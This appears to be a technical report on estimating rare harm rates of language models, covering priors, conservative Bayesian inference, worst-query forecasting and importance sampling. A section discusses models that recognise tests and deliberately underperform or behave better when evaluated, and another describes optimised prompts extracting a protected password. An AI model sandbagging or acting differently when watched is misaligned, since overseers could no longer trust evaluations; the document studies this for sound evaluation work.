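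Incident reports describe what happens in real use, including harms that nobody thought to test for. But they rarely say how many queries the system handled, so they give a count of incidents without a rate. They also miss harms that nobody noticed or reported. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want developers to update their risk estimates with incidents and test results, but list the lack of historical data among the main sources of uncertainty about AI.

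Testing a system's parts can provide information that would take far longer to get by testing the whole. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes BMW's approach to approving its first car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. In a simplified example, three sensors look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. A uniform prior for each sensor gives estimated failure rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 11 in a million. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops.

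The prior still has a large effect here. With Jeffreys priors, the estimate would be 5.7 in a million, about half as high. The independence assumption matters even more. If fog blinded two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the real failure rate would be at least 100 in a million. A developer who combines a model's own refusals with a separate filter has the same problem, because a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the filter.

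Results from other benchmarks are even weaker evidence. Touzet and colleagues stress that capability scores are inputs to a risk estimate, not measures of harm. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user messages and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the messages. Seeing no harm on such prompts is weak evidence about ordinary use unless the evaluator can link the two. It may be stronger evidence about deliberate attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

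Structured expert judgement can bring these sources together. Touzet and colleagues recommend checking the experts' calibration, for example whether events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Such checks are hard for very rare events, because the experts seldom find out whether they were right. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where careful safety assessments before operation turned out badly wrong.

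### Models that recognise a test

Results from earlier models, related benchmarks and the test itself can all mislead an evaluator if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Kaur cites research showing that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations. Running a test on a reference model known to have a dangerous capability can show whether the test would reveal that capability, but not if the model under test conceals it better than the reference model.

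In an invented example, an evaluator believes there is a 5% chance that the model always recognises the test and behaves well in it. With the other 95%, the model behaves the same in tests and in use, and its harm rate has one of the three priors above. A model that recognises the test is certain to produce 520 clean outputs, so Bayes' rule gives

P(recognises the test | clean result) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × C)

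where C is the chance of 520 clean outputs from a model that behaves the same everywhere. Under the uniform prior C is 1/521, and the evaluator's suspicion rises from 5% to 96%. Under the Jeffreys prior it rises to 68%, and under the log-uniform prior to only 8%. The uniform prior makes good behaviour so surprising that deception becomes the best explanation for it. An evaluator should therefore have a believable prior for honest behaviour before drawing conclusions about deception.

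In all three cases, passing the test makes the evaluator more suspicious, and further clean outputs of the same kind would never reduce that suspicion. To become less suspicious, the evaluator would need different evidence, such as outputs from real use where nothing suggested a test.

### Using only part of a belief

People who assess safety-critical software were working on this problem before language models existed. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, describe the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. Its emergency shutdown software had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant, which also had a simpler hardware backup, then found that one failure in 1,000 demands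 would be acceptable. At one stage, people seemed to argue that if they were fairly confident the software met the original requirement, they could safely assume it met the looser one.

Bishop and colleagues developed what is now known as *conservative Bayesian inference* to try to justify this argument. The assessor states only a belief that they can defend, such as "I am 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in 2,000". Many priors fit this belief. The method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic answer to the question at hand, so no other prior that fits the belief can give a worse answer.

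Before any testing, the worst prior puts the remaining 1% on a system that always fails. The assessor must then allow for a 1.05% chance of failure on the next demand, about 20 times the stated limit. After 50 demands without a failure, this chance drops to 0.057%, because a system that always fails would have failed during those demands.

The method also works for an evaluator who wants to show that a model's harm rate is at most one in 1,000. Suppose the evaluator's only stated belief is a 50% chance that the rate is at most one in 10,000. After n clean outputs, the method gives the lowest probability of meeting the one-in-1,000 limit that is consistent with this belief.

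1. Every possible rate p gets its prior probability times (1 − p)^n, the chance of a clean result at that rate.
2. The half of the prior at or below one in 10,000 counts in favour of the claim. Its contribution is smallest if all of it sits exactly at one in 10,000, where it is 0.5 × 0.9999^n.
3. The other half could be anywhere above one in 10,000. It does the most damage just above one in 1,000, where the claim is false but a clean result is still as likely as possible. There it contributes 0.5 × 0.999^n.
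4. The guaranteed posterior probability of the claim is therefore

0.5 × 0.9999^n / (0.5 × 0.9999^n + 0.5 × 0.999^n)

With n = 520, the two powers are 0.949 and 0.594, and the guarantee is 61%. With n = 5,000, the powers fall to 0.607 and 0.0067, and the guarantee rises to 99%. This guarantee is the zero-failure case of a theorem in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019). The theorem also covers tests with failures.

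The log-uniform prior from earlier also gives a 50% chance to rates of at most one in 10,000, so it fits the evaluator's statement. After 520 clean outputs, it gives the claim a probability of 95%. That is 34 points above the guarantee, and an evaluator who reports it is relying on the exact shape of the prior for the difference.

The guarantee still depends heavily on the one belief that the evaluator does state:

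| Belief before the test that the rate is at most one in 10,000 | Guaranteed belief in at most one in 1,000 after 520 clean outputs | The same after 5,000 | Clean outputs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 91% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 61% | 99% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 93% | 99.9% | 830 |

In every row, the 520 clean outputs multiply the odds by 1.6, which is the reciprocal of Kaur's likelihood ratio for rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. A developer who reports 93% after the test is mostly reporting what they believed before it, so they need to explain why they started at 90%.

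Conservative inference doesn't always require more testing than a default prior. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that wants to show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, whose rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. A standard non-Bayesian analysis requires 275 million miles without a death. With conservative inference, the company needs 69 million if it can justify 90% prior confidence that its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if it can justify only 10%.

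### Limits of the conservative method

No amount of clean data can support a claim of a lower rate of harm than the one in the original belief. An evaluator whose only stated belief concerns a rate of one in 10,000 gets no guarantee for one in 100,000, because the worst prior consistent with that belief puts no probability below one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues agree that this is too pessimistic to describe what a real expert would think after a very long clean record. The expert could add a belief about a lower rate, but people are poor at judging such low rates.

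The expert could also give some probability to the system having no faults at all. This may be reasonable for simple software with a formal proof of correctness. It is much harder to defend for a language model, because when a model samples from its full distribution over next words, every possible reply has some chance of appearing, including harmful ones.

Which prior is worst also depends on the question. The prior in the derivation above is the worst for the claim that the rate is at most one in 1,000. If evaluators reused it to calculate the chance that the next output is harmful, they would get 0.045% after 520 clean outputs. The worst prior for that question puts the upper half of its probability near a rate of 0.25%, where a clean test is still fairly likely, and gives 0.063%. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a paper on self-driving cars, Zhao,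 Salako and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior in this way always makes the result too optimistic.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) find the worst prior for an observable quantity, the chance of no failure in the next m demands. In one example, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also have none. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, the assessor needs 46,861.

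For the evaluator with the 50% belief, the guaranteed chance of no harm in the next million outputs is practically zero, because that belief allows a rate of exactly one in 10,000, at which about 100 of those outputs would be harmful. The evaluator using the log-uniform prior put the chance of no harm at 35%, and almost all of that comes from beliefs about rates that 520 outputs can't test.

The 2020 paper also extends the method to a new version of a system. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim above. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% confident, it needs 19 million, and if it is 80% confident, it needs 170 million. It would need only 69 million if it could justify the original 90% belief for the new version directly. In the 80% case, the worst prior assigns the 20%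 of doubt to the possibility that the old version is nearly perfect and the new one just misses the target. The old version's record is no evidence against that possibility. The same applies to a developer who wants to reuse the clean record of an earlier language model.

The guarantee covers only the choice of prior. If the outputs aren't independent, even the conservative answer can be too optimistic, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can have a large effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests whose results may be correlated.

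Few evaluators, if any, seem to have used conservative Bayesian inference on language models. The closest published work may be *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which also replaces a single prior with a set of priors. When a test finds no harm, the conservative method needs only one stated belief, the number of independent outputs and simple arithmetic. But outsiders often lack even the counts. In nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers for both harmful outputs and total outputs, and none with enough information to judge whether the outputs were independent.

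## How does this work for failures too rare to sample?

An evaluator who sees 520 clean outputs can't tell how close each request came to producing harm. One request may have had a one in 1,000 chance of producing harm and another one in a billion, but both outputs count as clean. Several research teams measure these differences and use them to estimate rates too low for ordinary sampling.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

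Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* starts from p(x), the chance that a newly sampled reply to query x is harmful. The evaluator estimates p(x) for perhaps 1,000 queries and wants to predict how high p(x) will get among a million. The target is the value of p(x) that only one query in n exceeds, written here as p_max(n).

The method first converts each probability to a score:

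score = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of 0.1% has a score of −1.93, and 50% has a score of 0.37. Let S be the share of queries above a given score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that S often falls exponentially at high scores, so that its logarithm follows a straight line:

ln S(score) ≈ a × score + b

The slope a is negative. Anthropic fits a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. At the target, S equals 1/n, so

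score(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Turning the score back into a probability gives a power law:

−ln p_max(n) = C × n^(−k), with k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

Estimating the target from the data therefore requires fitting two numbers, k and C. The team uses p_max to calculate three of the quantities defined earlier. The forecast for the worst query among n is p_max(n). The share of queries above a threshold, such as 50%, is 1/n, where n is the value at which p_max(n) equals that threshold. The team estimates the chance of at least one harmful reply by simulating a deployment, using the measured probabilities for ordinary queries and the power law for extreme ones.

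In an invented test of 1,000 queries, −ln p_max is 6.9, so the most dangerous query in a thousand produces harm about 0.1% of the time. The forecast for a million queries depends on k:

| k | Worst-query risk at a million queries | Share of queries that produce harm over half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 5% | one in 210 billion |
| 0.15 | 9% | one in 4.5 billion |
| 0.22 | 22% | one in 34 million |
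| 0.30 | 42% | one in 2.1 million |

The paper's formula for score(n) has ln n − b, but the derivation requires ln n + b. With k = 0.22, the printed formula would turn the measured 0.1% into 99.3%. Anyone who used it would notice immediately, so the error is probably only in the text.

Few people have an opinion about whether k is nearer 0.15 or 0.30, but some have one about the worst-query risk, for example because they know how well the best attacks on the previous model worked. A belief centred on a worst-query risk of 5% corresponds to k = 0.12.

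A vague prior on k can also distort the risk estimate. If the evaluator considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, this implies a 67% chance that the worst of a million queries produces harm more than half the time, and a 6% chance that it does so less than 1% of the time. The data may not correct this, because even if the line is exactly right, ten scores determine k only to within about a third of its value at best. An estimate of k = 0.22 is therefore compatible with true values of both 0.15 and 0.30.

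To check the forecasts, Anthropic had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, Anthropic replaced p(x) with the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate without sampling. It then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000.

The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 235 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The risks in this test spanned dozens of orders of magnitude, and 72% of the power-law forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts of the share of queries above a threshold were off by a factor of about six, compared with about 4,500 for the simpler method.

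A smaller test measured something closer to what an evaluator wants to know. The team sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key term. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for using the highest risk among the initial queries as the forecast, without fitting a curve. The forecasts extended at most from 100 queries to 10,000.

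The team also predicted which of two query-writing models would find the more dangerous query for the same cost. Its predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the actual risks differed more than a hundredfold, the predictions were right 79% of the time.

No test increased the number of queries more than a thousandfold, which is far short of a real deployment. The small and large sets of queries also came from the same source, a condition that attackers who adapt to a model would break.

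### Why the forecast misses

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, compare the forecast for the highest score in a deployment with the highest score that actually occurs. They split the difference into four parts:

error = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

- The *rank term* comes from fitting a line to a few sorted scores. Its typical size depends on how many scores the line uses and how much larger the deployment is than the test. On average, it makes the forecast too high in nearly every realistic setting.
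- The *curvature term* appears if the real relation bends. The forecast is too high if extreme scores are rarer than the line implies, and too low if they are more common.
- The *occupancy term* appears if the deployment contains a rare group of dangerous queries that the test happened to miss. It makes the forecast too low.

The remainder shrinks as the test grows, as long as the distribution of scores is smooth enough.

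The rank term helps explain one of Anthropic's results. Even if an evaluator knew p_max(n) exactly, the worst of n queries would exceed it about 63% of the time, because the chance that none of them does is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%. But Anthropic's forecasts of worst-query risk were too low only 34% of the time, so they tended to overestimate it.

Curvature in the logarithm of S is hard to rule out in advance. Extreme value theory covers normal distributions, but their log S keeps curving however high the score. Schwarzer and Niekum examined four measures, including reply length and toxicity, on a large collection of real chatbot conversations and found that the shape of the extremes varied greatly between measures and between sample sizes.

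The occupancy term is the most worrying for safety. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 random queries has a 90% chance of including no such query, while a million queries would include about 100. The worst-query risk at a million queries is therefore at least 50%, whatever value of k we estimate from the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation on purpose. They gave a small language model a secret password to protect, then sent it many ordinary prompts and a few highly optimised ones, all meant to extract the password. In one illustration, the line predicted that the most successful prompt would work 35% of the time, but the real figure was 93%.

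They then trained the model so that its failures would follow the line more closely. In the illustration, the forecast became almost exact, but the real figure rose to 98%, so a predictable model isn't necessarily safe. In the main experiments, they blocked training steps that would have raised a prompt's risk. On passwords the model hadn't seen in training, the forecast's squared error fell about 60-fold, and leaks also became far less likely. But the dangerous prompts in training and testing came from the same artificial mixture, so the experiments don't show whether the training would help with a new kind of attack.

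### A line between two models

Pernice and Aranguri, whose method is the basis of the blended-model evaluation, estimate a narrower quantity, the rate at which one model, Qwen 3 4B, complies with one harmful prompt. They fit a separate line for each prompt, so each estimate depends on two fitted numbers, the line's height and slope.

For each prompt, the method starts at alpha = 0.95, near the original model, and moves towards the less safe variant in steps of 0.05. It samples ten outputs at each setting and stops when at least half comply. It then moves back towards the original model, sampling between 13 and 100 outputs per setting, until it reaches a setting where none comply. Finally, it fits a least-squares line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extends the line to alpha = 1 to get the estimate.

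The "30× fewer rollouts" in the title of their post means 30 times fewer sampled outputs. They tested this on HarmBench prompts with which the model never complied in 100 attempts. They then tried each prompt 100,000 times to separate those with at least one compliant reply from those with none. A method does well if it tends to give higher estimates to prompts in the first group. By this standard, theirs matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer outputs.

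The method therefore saves work in sorting prompts, and it would sort them equally well if every estimate were 100 times too high. Pernice and Aranguri plot estimated and measured rates for some randomly chosen prompts but give no average error. The groups are also imprecise, since a prompt with a real rate of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of producing no compliant reply in 100,000 attempts.

The stopping rule may push the estimates upwards. Suppose the real rate at some setting is 0.5% and the evaluator takes 100 outputs. There is a 61% chance that none comply, and the method then leaves out that setting. If at least one complies, the measured rate is at least 1% and averages 1.3%. The line therefore includes such settings only when their measured rates are too high, which tends to raise its far end.

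If fewer than two settings produce any compliant replies, the method can't fit a line and defaults to a predicted rate of one in a million. On average, this happened for fewer than one prompt in 100. The default makes little difference to how well the method sorts prompts, but an evaluator who needs the rate itself would be reporting a number that isn't based on data.

Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the method needs a less safe variant and that the linear relationship may not hold in other settings. They suggest that the same procedure could estimate how often a whole series of automated attacks succeeds, but they haven't tested this.

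### Reweighting outputs from a less safe model

*Importance sampling* also uses a less safe model, but it needs no line. The evaluator samples outputs from the less safe model and weights each harmful one by how much less likely the deployed model is to produce the same text:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ h(y) × p_deployed(y) / p_unsafe(y)

N is the number of outputs, and h(y) is 1 if output y is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 300 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and each harmful output is 3,000 times less likely under the deployed model than under the model that generated it. The estimated harm rate is then 0.3/3,000, or one in 10,000.

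Over many repetitions, the average estimate equals the deployed model's real failure rate if the less safe model can produce every output that the deployed model can. This method doesn't fit a curve, so it has no slope that needs a prior.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with extrapolation as ways to estimate how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They used very small language models so that they could measure rates as low as one in a billion by running over four billion random inputs. Their version of importance sampling changes the inputs instead of the model, choosing ones that make the rare token more likely. With about 65,000 runs each, two importance sampling methods beat two that extrapolated from the model's internal calculations.

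Importance sampling can fail when examples of the rare event are hard to find. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code that nobody can work back to the input. Finding an input that produces one particular code would be practically impossible, but that code's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full replies from five open models. Across all their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than direct sampling. For the same 313 harmful requests as in their repeated-sampling test, estimates from 1,000 outputs per request mostly agreed with rates measured from 10,000. But they left out requests for which none of the 10,000 outputs was harmful, so the comparison provides little evidence of the method's accuracy for rates far below one in 10,000. One of their estimates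 is five in a trillion, which direct sampling can't confirm.

An estimate can also be wrong without any sign of it. Suppose one in 10,000 of the deployed model's replies is harmful, and half of those harmful replies are of a kind that the less safe model produces only once in 100,000 outputs. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the less safe model would miss that kind 99% of the time, so the estimate would usually be about half the real rate. In the other 1% of cases, the estimate would be about 50 times too high.

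Pernice and Aranguri found that their line sorted prompts better than importance sampling did. But they sampled directly from the less safe variant, while Angell and colleagues first search for a version that makes the estimates less variable. The gap between the two methods might be smaller if the comparison included that search.

An accurate harm rate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to the rate in deployment, where users word the same request differently. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated harm rate was 1.3 in 10 million for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 28% for the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings of that request.

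Angell and colleagues therefore tried to predict the worst risk among unseen queries. They used a random 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict how likely the rest were to contain a query above various risk thresholds. The predictions were accurate, but nearly every request in the remaining 70% had another version in the 30%, so new kinds of request would be a harder test. To forecast a deployment far larger than the test, an evaluator would again need a curve such as Anthropic's, which would reintroduce k.

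### Adding a prior on the target

None of these methods uses a prior on the target quantity. Anthropic fits its line by least squares and leaves uncertainty estimates to future work. Schwarzer and Niekum mention a "prior over deployment sizes", but it only sets each size's weight in training. Pernice and Aranguri's default of one in a million is the closest to a target prior, but it does not depend on what the evaluator knows about the prompt.

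An evaluator could add a prior to the power-law forecast as follows.

1. Define the target. Here it is p_max at a million queries, for a stated model, source of queries, sampling setting and judge.
2. Before looking at the scores, state a belief about the target as a probability. For example, the evaluator might expect 5% and be 95% sure that it lies between 0.5% and 19%. On the score scale, this is a normal distribution with mean −1.10 and standard deviation 0.30.
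3. Rewrite the line so that the target score T is a parameter: score(n) = T − k × ln(1,000,000/n).
4. State a second belief, about the risk at a smaller number of queries such as 1,000, and rule out any combination in which the risk falls as queries are added. Together, the two beliefs determine the prior on k.
5. Replace least squares with a likelihood. If the line is right, the amounts by which the nine highest scores exceed the tenth behave like independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean k.
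6. Add a discrepancy term to T, because the line may bend or the test may have missed a group of queries.
7. Calculate the posterior for T, convert it back to a probability, and report it beside the result without the prior.

To keep the arithmetic short, treat the risk at 1,000 queries as known and leave out the discrepancy term. In the invented test with k = 0.22, the standard error of k is about 0.073. The line then gives a target score of −0.41 with a standard error of 0.51. Combining this with the prior as two normal distributions gives:

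| | Worst-query risk at a million queries (median) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Line alone | 22% | 1.7% to 57% |
| Prior alone | 5% | 0.5% to 19% |
| Both | 8% | 1.6% to 22% |

The combined estimate is closer to the prior because ten scores contain little information about k, so the evaluator should be able to explain where the 5% came from. Fits for other behaviours or earlier models could provide evidence for a prior on k, as in a hierarchical model.

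The discrepancy term in step 6 shouldn't be symmetric if the evaluator is mainly concerned about missing a group of queries, because a missed group can only raise the worst-query risk. For example, the evaluator could give a 10% chance to a large upward gap and a 90% chance to a small gap in either direction.

The evaluator can make the log10 rate at alpha = 1 a parameter of Pernice and Aranguri's line and put the prior on it. The evaluator then fits the line with a binomial likelihood instead of least squares. This likelihood can use settings with no compliant replies, which avoids the upward bias from leaving them out. The default is also no longer needed, because if the counts can't determine a line, the posterior stays close to the prior and is suitably wide.

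With importance sampling, the evaluator puts a prior directly on the harm rate and multiplies that prior by an approximate likelihood for the estimate. The likelihood should allow for rare outputs with very large weights.

### Testing whether the prior helps

A prior on the target may be easier to defend than a prior on k but still make forecasts worse. An evaluator can check for this in cases where someone has measured the rate with a much larger sample.

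1. Collect many such cases, preferably from different behaviours and models, and set some aside. Pernice and Aranguri's prompts with 100,000 outputs each would be one source.
2. Write down a rule for choosing the prior, using only the cases that were not set aside. The rule might be to centre it on the previous model's rate.
3. For each held-out case, make forecasts from a small part of the data in three ways: with the curve alone, with the prior alone, and with both.
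4. Score all three against the measured rates.
5. Check whether the 95% intervals contain about 95% of the measured rates, separately for the rarest harms and the longest extrapolations.
6. Estimate the uncertainty in the comparison by resampling whole behaviours or models, since queries about the same substance aren't independent evidence.

It is important to compare the combined forecast with the forecast from the prior alone, to see whether the measurements improved it. Comparing it with the forecast from the curve alone shows whether the prior helped.

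The score in step 4 should reward honest forecasts. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters can't expect to do better by reporting something other than what they believe. Wu and Hilton use a proper rule called the Itakura–Saito loss. For a measured rate p and an estimate q, it is

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The larger penalty for underestimates suits safety work. The posterior mean is the best single number to report under this loss, and for a rare harm it can be much higher than the median. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more general loss that stays finite and has an adjustable asymmetry.

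The evaluator can score a whole distribution by the logarithm of the probability density it assigned to the measured value. Suppose a much larger test later puts the worst-query risk in the invented example at 9%. The combined forecast assigned this value about three times the density that the line alone did, so the prior helped. If the measured risk were 42%, the combined forecast would have assigned it only about 1/1,300 of the density that the line alone did. One such failure would outweigh several successes, so this score would reveal an overconfident prior. When the held-out sample contains no harmful outputs, the evaluator can score the probability each forecast assigned to a count of zero.

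This kind of test requires rates that someone can measure. Wu and Hilton could measure rates down to one in a billion only because their models had at most four layers and the event was a single token. For full replies from a large model, the held-out rates will mostly be above one in 100,000. A prior that improves those forecasts could still be wrong about rarer harms, particularly if they come from a kind of query missing from the test cases.
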